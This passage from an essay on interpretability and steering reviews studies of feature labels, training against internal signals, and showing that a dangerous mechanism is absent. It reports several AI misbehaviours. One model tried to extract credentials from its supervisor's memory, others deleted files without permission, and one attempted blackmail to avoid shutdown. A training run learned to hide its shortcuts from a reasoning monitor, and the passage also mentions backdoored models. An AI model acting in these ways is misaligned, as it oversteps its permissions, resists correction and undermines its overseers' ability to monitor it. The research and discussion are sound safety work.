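| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
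| A direction trained for both detection and steering | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by how well it detects | 91.7% | 0.157 |
| Probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |

Prompting was much better at changing behaviour than the other methods, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the bigger one, while the score of the best steering direction fell slightly.

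The probes matter more for the question of understanding, because they were among the best detectors and the worst tools for steering. Similarly, choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A direction can therefore track a concept closely without being much use for steering the model toward it.

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so the comparison may seem unfair to steering. But that training is a good reason to use prompting when the goal is to change a product. The case for steering is stronger when an instruction cannot produce the desired change, as when researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

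### Choosing features by their effects

The autoencoders performed poorly partly because of the choice of features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes. To find output features, they strongly amplify a feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words associated with that feature become.

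One feature responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. Another feature, associated with hair, strongly affected the output, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored highly as both input features and output features.

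Keeping only features with a strong effect on output raised the AxBench score at one layer of the larger Gemma model from 0.293 to 0.546. That is close to LoRA's 0.602 at the same layer, but about half of prompting's 1.075. The 0.546 is an average over the kept features alone, so the result is of little use to a developer whose concept has no feature with a strong effect.

Better labels can help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with the best-matched features came close to LoRA on several topics but did worse than prompting. This remained largely true when they skipped the check on each feature's output, which surprised them. A careful label based only on correlation can therefore identify a feature that has the expected effect, at least for the concepts that features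 match best.

The features most strongly correlated with a behaviour may not be the most effective ones for steering it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features this way gave worse steering than was possible.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary result Anthropic published in May, examines features that look alike but have different effects. When a model had to name the colour of grass in one word, two features for "green" were active. Both responded to similar texts and made similar words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

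The researchers saw the difference when they looked at the later features that each one feeds into. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for writing the word "green". The other was connected mainly to features for the colour codes used in web pages.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored each ranking by

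(rank given to the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating texts, the usual basis for a label, Opus 4.7 did little better than guessing, and even with all the information, the predictions were far from reliable. Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also chose features that were easy to confuse, so labels probably work better in ordinary cases.

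The same problem arises with behaviour that matters for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and amplified them in Claude Haiku 4.5, in the test where an email assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of them led the model to attempt blackmail. The connections between features had suggested this, because that feature led to others about acting on desperation, while the rest led to features about discussing it. An auditor who chose which feature to monitor by the label "desperation" alone might well have picked the wrong one.

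### Side effects

Newer steering methods do much better than those in AxBench, and some beat prompting on AxBench's measures. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models to see what else they change. The side effects they listed included losses in general knowledge and mathematics, changes in social bias, and changes in how often the model refused harmful requests.

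No steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting without also causing greater side effects on average. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. The average weights eleven measures equally, but the methods ranked differently on different measures, so it may not suit every user. A clinic, for example, would care far more about its model's medical knowledge than about its fluency.

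Yang and colleagues also used directions built from English examples to steer the model while it answered in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some results for the smaller model, as changes in scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
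| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR, a newer trained method | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The simple difference direction had the same intended effect in other languages but damaged relevance more than twice as much. A tester who checked only that the concept still appeared would conclude that the method worked equally well in every language.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. These gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the direction, so they depended on the direction and were not a general result of disturbing the model. The directions seem to have included other concepts besides the intended one, as the anger direction in the small network also included urgency.

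Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to a model, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research. That seems about right on current evidence, although these comparisons used small models from 2024. Yang and colleagues point out that steering also has a practical advantage, because its strength is adjustable. A developer can adjust a number much more easily than make an instruction slightly more forceful.

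### A feature for risky code

Anthropic ran some of the most informative steering experiments on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one coding session, the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed change but lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, studied the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

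A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points in the session and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the supervisor's memory. The label therefore seems accurate, which suggests that suppressing the feature should make the model behave more safely and amplifying it should make the model more reckless.

The first half of the prediction was right. With the feature suppressed, the model did not consider searching the supervisor's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. But moderate amplification also reduced the search for credentials. In those runs, the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made its text incoherent.

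In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification made the model mostly refuse. Anthropic gives no figures for these settings.

Anthropic's explanation is that such features have two roles. They represent the risky action, which can make the model more likely to think of it and do it, and they also represent the action as bad, which can trigger a refusal. A simple invented formula shows how the two could combine. Suppose amplifying the feature by a strength s pushes the model towards the action by 2s and towards refusal by s². The net push towards the action is

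2s − s²

This is +1 at strength 1, zero at strength 2 and −3 at strength 3. A researcher who tested only strength 1 would conclude that the feature causes the bad action, while one who tested only strength 3 would conclude that the feature prevents it. In the credential case, the push towards refusal would have to be larger from the start.

As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was low, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so this is weak evidence at best. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers came up with it after seeing them. A better test would identify the features that trigger the refusal, suppress them, and check whether amplification then makes the bad action more common at every strength.

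### Calm directions and destructive actions

In other experiments, Anthropic collected coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers restarted each session many times from just before that action and steered the model as it continued.

They steered the model with directions for personality traits and for emotions, the latter built from stories about characters who felt them. Contrary to what one might expect, steering towards calm made the model less careful, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made it more careful.

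| Direction added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic suggests that the positive directions push the model to act immediately, while the negative ones push it to reason first, which usually makes the risks more apparent. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion directions were likewise more active just before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, while the negative and careful ones were less active. This makes it less likely that the effect is only an artifact of steering.

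If steering works mainly by changing how much the model deliberates, a developer could use a simpler fix and require the model to reason before any action that is hard to undo, without steering its "emotions". Researchers could test this by making the model deliberate in every run and checking whether steering along the emotion directions still changed its behaviour. If it did not, they would have found, by experimenting on internals, a safeguard that anyone could apply without access to them.

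### What a correct label predicts

None of the labels in these cases was exactly wrong. The "green" feature that left the answer unchanged does respond to green, and the "peaceful" direction does come from stories about peaceful characters. Labels of this kind predict when a feature will be active, which can be enough for a monitor.

Repairing a model by changing a feature requires predicting what the change will do, which depends on how the rest of the model uses that feature. The label "unsafe and risky code" did not indicate that strengthening the feature could either increase or reduce bad behaviour, depending on the setting and how much the feature was strengthened. Training can also change a feature's effect, making an earlier prediction wrong. Anyone who wants to use a feature for control therefore has to measure its effect at several strengths, in both directions, on varied inputs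 and on the version of the model that people will use.

This weakens the tractability argument a little. Its second premise was that knowing a mechanism narrows the repair, but a feature's label describes only a small part of a mechanism. The connections that Goel and colleagues traced are a larger part, and they did improve predictions. So the evidence fits the view that more complete knowledge gives more control, but the knowledge researchers have is mostly less complete.

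### What a steering result proves

Researchers also use steering to draw conclusions about how a model works. If adding an "honesty" direction makes a model more honest, they may conclude that they have found how the model represents honesty. To check this, they usually test whether random directions of the same size have less effect.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show how little this check can establish. They tested a direction meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with three groups of 320 other directions, adjusting the strength of every direction so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

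| Comparison directions | Directions with a larger effect than the real one | Directions fairly similar to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, but within the main patterns of the model's activations | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Built from the same examples, with the two answers swapped at random | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The real direction easily beat the random ones, but this is an easy test to pass because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always at nearly right angles to any direction that matters. The real direction narrowly missed the strict threshold that the researchers had set in advance for beating the directions built from swapped examples.

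That failure is also hard to interpret, because the four directions that did better than the real one were all very similar to it. If all the examples differ along roughly the same line, swapping some of them at random often leaves a direction close to that line. The test therefore compared the real direction partly with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the comparison directions are, so readers can judge what the test could rule out.

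A successful steering experiment shows that changing the activations along a particular direction, by a particular amount and on particular inputs, changes the output. It is often a poor intervention in Woodward's terms, because steering along the direction may alter several things at once, and any of them could be responsible. It also does not show that the model relies on that direction without steering. Braun found that different kinds of prompt produced different directions for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well, so success with one direction does not identify a unique mechanism.

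A failed intervention is also inconclusive. When suppressing a feature changes nothing, other parts of the model may be compensating for it (the hydra effect), or the researchers may have tested it with the wrong question. Suppressing the web-colour feature had no effect on the model's answer about the colour of grass, but Goel and colleagues expected from the feature's connections that it would matter when someone asks for the code for green. When they suppressed it during that question, the model gave the code for blue instead. Predicting a new effect from a proposed mechanism and then finding it is much better evidence than steering alone.

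## Using knowledge of internals during training

Steering works only while someone applies it, and it often damages a model's other abilities. Developers more often fix a model by training it further and releasing the new version. If knowledge of internals makes that training work better, everyone who uses the new version benefits, so applying this knowledge during training is a likely way for greater tractability to improve safety.

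Developers can use internals to choose training data, to alter a model's activations while it learns, or to decide which answers earn a reward.

### Screening data with persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues showed how to find the direction for a character trait from a written description of it. For the trait "evil", the procedure is:

1. A language model writes some instructions to be evil, some instructions to be helpful, and a set of questions.
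2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model discards answers that do not follow their instruction.
4. The researchers average the activations over each group of answers and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Developers need only a description of the trait to find its vector, so they can use this method before any harm is done. OpenAI, by contrast, found its "toxic persona" feature by comparing a model before and after harmful training.

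To screen a dataset, they compare its answers with those the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = average trait score of the dataset's answers − average trait score of the model's own answers to the same questions

Suppose two datasets both have an average evil score of 3. The first contains questions about crime fiction, to which the model's own answers score 2.6, so the difference is 0.4. The second contains ordinary questions, to which the model's own answers score 0.5. The difference is 2.5, so training on this dataset is likely to change the model much more.

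Chen and colleagues tested this on two small open models, looking at evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The scores predicted which datasets would strengthen each trait. In a collection of real conversations, the scores also identified harmful examples that a language model reading the text did not flag, such as answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up. This is an advantage over a black-box filter, and the developer can act on it by leaving those examples out.

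### Supplying a bad trait so the model does not learn it

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors during training. Surprisingly, they steered the model towards the bad trait by adding that trait's persona vector to the model's activations while it learned.

Suppose the model's evil score is 1 and the training data fit best at a score of 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until the score reached 5. If steering adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the score returns to 1 when the steering stops. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method this way. If steering adds 6, training has to lower the score by 2 to compensate, and the released model scores −1.

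The researchers reported little or no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Subtracting the vector from a finished model did more damage.

An independent comparison by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, is less favourable. They looked for ways to protect companies that let customers train their models. A customer's narrow dataset, such as one of insecure code, can make a model misbehave broadly. A good defence should prevent this while still letting the model learn what the customer wants, which might include the narrow behaviour itself. The table summarises their findings.

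| Defence | Uses activations | Prevents broad misbehaviour | Learns harmless tasks | Can still learn the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with an "evil" persona vector | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Penalising changes in the model's predictions | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
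| Adding random good examples | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding selected good examples | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persona steering worked very well when the model learned from written examples, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and a model steered towards evil may rarely give one that earns a reward.

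The instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" is the obvious baseline. The overall verdict on it was the same, although it worked less well on a model with 7 billion weights than on one with 32 billion.

The best defence selected good examples by how much more they surprised misaligned models than an aligned one:

score = (misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) ÷ (aligned model's loss + a small constant)

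Loss here measures how improbable each token of the answer is under a model. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. The method requires access to a model's predictions but no knowledge of what its activations mean. It also requires deliberately training some misaligned models first, though not on the customer's data.

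### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and removes the unwanted direction during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They first look for candidate directions, using a sparse autoencoder or a statistical method that finds the main ways activations vary. They then read texts that activate each direction and choose the ones that represent an unwanted concept. While the model trains, they set its score along each chosen direction to zero:

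ablated activations = activations − (activations · direction) × direction

Subtracting anger from the angry French message in the three-activation network had the same effect. During training, anything the model adds along the anger direction is removed before later layers can use it. Using anger therefore can't help the model fit the training data, so training has to fit the data some other way. Nothing is removed when the finished model runs.

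Casademunt and colleagues tried this on three tasks. When they trained models on insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by a factor of about ten, and the models learned the coding task as well as they did without it. The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems whose training data contained a misleading cue. The method required no changes to the training data, which would help a developer who couldn't get better data.

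This method depends more on understanding than persona steering does, because somebody has to recognise the unwanted concept from the texts that activate it. Choosing the wrong concept could remove something useful, and missing one could leave the model another bad way to fit the data. Doing equally well on the training task also doesn't show that the model has kept all its other abilities.

### Rewards computed from internal features

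Developers can easily reward a model for a program that passes its tests, but checking every factual claim in a long answer takes a lot of time and money. Researchers at Goodfire tried using a model's own activations as the checker. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Their procedure was:

1. Gemma answered questions that call for long factual answers.
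2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, found the claims in these answers and checked them by searching the web.
3. The researchers trained one probe on Gemma's activations to locate claims and another to predict which were false.
4. When the probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it.
5. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections.
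6. Reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma for high scores, provided its text was also readable and relevant.

The full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. It used probes to flag claims and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
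| Corrections and retractions dealt with the false claims themselves | 13 |

A company that released the trained model without the monitoring system would get only the 10 per cent reduction. The original model, before this training, had a reduction of roughly 31 per cent with the monitor and inserted corrections, so a large part of the benefit came from detection rather than the changed weights.

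General ability declined only slightly. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other tests changed by a point or less. Gemma made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by saying less.

The fairest baseline for the probes is Gemma judging its own corrections in words. When Prasad and colleagues used each method to choose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The activations therefore contained information that Gemma did not express well when asked. The probes' advantage over Gemini was cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, and the researchers estimated that it would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search. They did not train a model with Gemini's rewards, so it is unknown whether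 that model would have been more accurate.

Gemini also graded the final results, so it might have repeated mistakes that the probes had learned from it. The researchers checked many of its labels by hand, which reduces but does not remove this worry.

### The objection to training against a signal

Many safety researchers object to rewarding a model based on what its internals show. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and use methods of examining how the model produced it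 only to detect misbehavior.

The argument holds even if the model does not want to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever earns a better score. A model can get a better score from a detector by giving up the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses, and the score alone does not favour either.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a detector catches 80 of these cases. After the company trains the model against the detector, the detector raises only 10 alarms. If it still catches 80 per cent of cheating, the model now cheats on 12 or 13 tasks, and the training has greatly reduced cheating. But if the model cheats as often as before, the detector now catches only one case in ten. The company sees 10 alarms either way, so it can no longer use the detector to tell whether the model has become safer or just harder to monitor.

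Experiments that use a model's internals during training have had mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by penalising a probe's score. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could make a model either honest or evasive, depending on the training setup.

As models' written reasoning reveals less, losing reliable ways to read their activations could also do more harm. If a company used its methods of reading activations in training to fix one fault, and this made the methods unreliable, it might then miss several other faults.

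### A penalty applied by accident

Google has described a similar case involving written reasoning. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's solutions, was accidentally applied to its reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

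Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an improvement even though the behaviour had become worse.

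Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the affected run was small and not part of any released model. The effect may also differ between companies' models. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and points out that Gemini models have been better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows.

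The case is strong evidence that training on a signal can make it less informative, but weaker evidence about activations. A model can often leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still produce the same solution, but it needs its activations to compute that solution. Hiding something there might therefore be harder or make the model worse at its task. This isn't guaranteed, because a probe reads only a small part of what the activations contain.

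The result also depends on what else the training rewards. Google's model probably still earned rewards when a shortcut worked, so training encouraged it to keep taking shortcuts and stop mentioning them. Goodfire's procedure did not reward false claims, which may be why Gemma improved.

As a precaution, Goodfire also ran its reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. After training, the probes worked equally well for choosing corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, so training had not noticeably made them less reliable. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might eventually teach the model to write text that fools the probes.

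### Uses that may preserve the signal

Some researchers think the objection is too broad. Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and a model can learn to satisfy those without becoming better. These researchers see whether internals are a worse target as an empirical question, which banning the research would leave unanswered.

Choosing training data is the easiest use to defend, because a persona vector scores the examples before training begins and training doesn't reward the model for changing the score. The objection to training against a probe still applies, in a weaker form, if a company keeps trying new datasets until a probe finds nothing wrong, because the company is then selecting for models that pass the probe.

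Persona steering and concept ablation fall in between. Neither rewards a low score on a detector, but training can still work around both. If the model can fit the data in a harmless way, training may lead it there, since that is easier than working around the intervention. For example, a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming evil in general. The methods are riskier when the bad behaviour is the best way to earn the reward, because training then favours workarounds that bring the behaviour back.

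Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward use of internals to train language models, but defends a design based on the human brain. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even far away, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into rewards. Byrnes argues that these rewards change what people want, while experience separately corrects what they believe. The rewards therefore do not directly teach the brain to hide its beliefs from the part that reads them.

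Language models have no such separation. Byrnes also concedes that the design could still fail. If a system happened to deceive in a way that didn't trigger the detector, the reward would teach it to keep doing so. The same could happen with Goodfire's frozen copy.

For methods that do reward a model for its internals, the main safeguard is a second detector that the developer never uses in training. In the cheating example, suppose this detector also caught 80 of the 100 cases at first. If it now also catches only 10, the model has probably improved. If it still catches 80, the model has learned only to avoid the first detector.

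Training against one detector and reserving another works only if the two are different enough that training against the first does not make the second unreliable. Two probes trained on the same examples might fail together, so a verbaliser or a behavioural test that the model does not recognise would be a better second detector. Defenders also prefer to keep the training probe fixed. Repeatedly retraining it to catch new forms of the behaviour would make it more effective for training, but might eventually leave nothing in the model that any probe could read. The developer also has to use the reserved detector sparingly, because adjusting the training each time it detects the behaviour would gradually make it part of the training too.

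## Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

A detector covers only the kinds of misbehaviour it can recognise, even if the developer has kept it out of training. Before releasing a very capable model, the developer would like to know that it contains no mechanism at all for deceiving people. Amodei hopes that scanning a model's internals will one day come close to showing this. Such a scan would improve safety in a way that behavioural tests cannot, because it would also cover situations nobody had thought to test.

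### Finding nothing in part of a model

Researchers who report that they "found no deception circuit" are claiming much less than that none exists. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computation, which could miss a deception circuit in the other 70 per cent. The example also assumes that researchers can measure such a percentage, which is difficult.

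How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on the chance that it would have found the mechanism if there were one. If p is the probability of a dangerous mechanism before the search, and d is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after finding nothing is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table shows the result when p is 10 per cent.

| Chance that the search would have found the mechanism | Probability that the model has it anyway |
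|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Researchers can estimate d by planting mechanisms and counting how many they find, as in auditing games. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of mechanism they thought to plant, and planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones.

The value of d can differ from the share of the model that the analysis covers. Suppose the analysis covers 30 per cent of a model, and a deception circuit has five parts scattered at random through it. The analysis would include at least one part about 83 per cent of the time, but all five only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Partial coverage is therefore almost useless if researchers need to see the whole circuit, though quite useful if they can identify it from one part. A single part may often look innocent. For example, a model has to keep track of what people believe in order to deceive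 them, but also to explain things to them well.

The choice of inputs matters too. Anthropic's backdoored models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. Researchers could have traced every computation on such prompts without seeing the models insert a security flaw.

Labels can also mislead a search. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malice, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless label might contribute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a real example of a label that omits what a component does. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth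 Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so someone searching the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

Researchers who say they have removed a mechanism are also claiming that it is absent. They can be wrong because of the hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled part. For example, disabling a deception circuit might stop deception in every test they run, while a backup pathway still produces it on other inputs.

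Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of this research. Wrongly claiming that a mechanism is absent can leave people worse off than making no claim. If the model's developer wrongly announced that it had no mechanism for confusing children's doses with adults', the clinic might stop sending dose questions to the pharmacist.

### Searching a stand-in for the model

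Many searches for a dangerous mechanism examine the model only indirectly. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, the features they study belong to the autoencoder, a separate network. It is trained to reproduce the model's activations, whether or not it computes them the way the model does.

A stand-in for the modular-addition network could add the two numbers and subtract twelve when the total is too large, and its answers would always match the network's. Someone who searched the stand-in for a Fourier transform would find none, but would be wrong to conclude that the network had none.

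An autoencoder is a closer copy than this, because it has to match the model's internal activations as well as its answers. But Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct those activations by a different method, so a low reconstruction error does not show that it has captured the model's computation. The copy is also incomplete. Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests suggested that an autoencoder had discarded relevant information, and a dangerous mechanism could depend on such information. A copy may also contain features or circuits that the original lacks.

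Researchers can check a stand-in with an interchange intervention. They run the model on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and record how the answer changes, then do the same at the matching place in the stand-in. If the two use the same mechanism, the answers should change in the same way. In the clock example, the stand-in holds a plain total, such as 14, and researchers would find no matching value in the network. Barez and colleagues suggest also using this test during training to produce more faithful stand-ins. They also hope for a theory of how far a stand-in's computation can differ from the original's at a given level of accuracy. Without such a theory, finding no deception circuit in a stand-in is weak evidence that the model has none.

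### An explanation that researchers revised twice

Searching the original network does not guarantee a correct explanation either, even when the network is tiny. Several groups of researchers have studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. It has only one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs.

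*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed that the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the result. Four lines of evidence supported this explanation, which comes from representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rearrangements and similar operations as matrices.

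*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, studied the same task and proposed a different mechanism, in which each neuron helps determine whether the answer belongs to a particular coset. A coset here is a set of related rearrangements, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third place. The network combines information from many neurons to identify the answer.

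Both accounts were incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains what each had observed. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects instead of five. The network represents the objects as the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each rearrangement of the objects turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. Matrices describe these movements, as the first account held, and the movements that take one given corner to another form a coset, as in the second.

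The earlier accounts left gaps. The first did not explain how the network multiplies matrices using its rule of replacing negative numbers with zero. The second fit many sets of weights, including some that would perform badly.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network, which is usually better evidence than observation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, they got qualitatively similar results. An explanation can therefore pass a causal test and still be wrong about the mechanism.

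The earlier work still had value, since both groups had found real patterns. But they missed part of the network's structure even though the network was very small, they had full access to it, and they understood its task completely. Barez and colleagues argue from this case that a mechanistic finding is the best explanation of the current evidence, and that later evidence may overturn it. A claim that a mechanism is absent from a large language model is much more vulnerable to such revision.

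### What full understanding can prove

In some small networks, researchers have understood enough to prove things about performance. The modular-addition network is probably the best-known example of a nearly complete explanation. It uses a Fourier transform and trigonometric identities, and on a twelve-hour clock the method works roughly like this. The network turns each number into an angle, at 30 degrees an hour, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. It combines the waves for these angles into a wave for their sum, and scores each possible answer by

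score = cos(30° × (9 + 5 − answer))

The correct answer, 2, scores 1 because twelve hours make a full turn. The wrong answer 3 scores nearly as much, 0.87, so the network also uses waves of other frequencies. A wave that turns five times as fast gives 1 for the correct answer and −0.87 for 3. Adding the two waves gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for 3 and no more than 1 for any other hour.

Even this account left the network's nonlinear step unexplained. Wu and colleagues cite later work by Yip and others, who worked out what that step contributes and used this to calculate limits on the network's errors.

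In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the general approach on a different task. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by paying more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copying the number that receives the most attention.

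The researchers wrote programs that read a model's weights and calculate an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. Wherever they could not explain part of the model, they assumed that this part lowered accuracy as much as possible. The table gives average results.

| Method of proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
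| Use the way the model's parts combine | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore which parts barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first method requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy. The second relies on a fact about how these models work. If a model answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the full sequence they come from. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

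The second method saves much more computation as the problem grows. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 69 billion times as many inputs, but the second method would need only about six times as much computation. Its guarantee might be weaker, though. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a proof about its behaviour would need some kind of shortcut.

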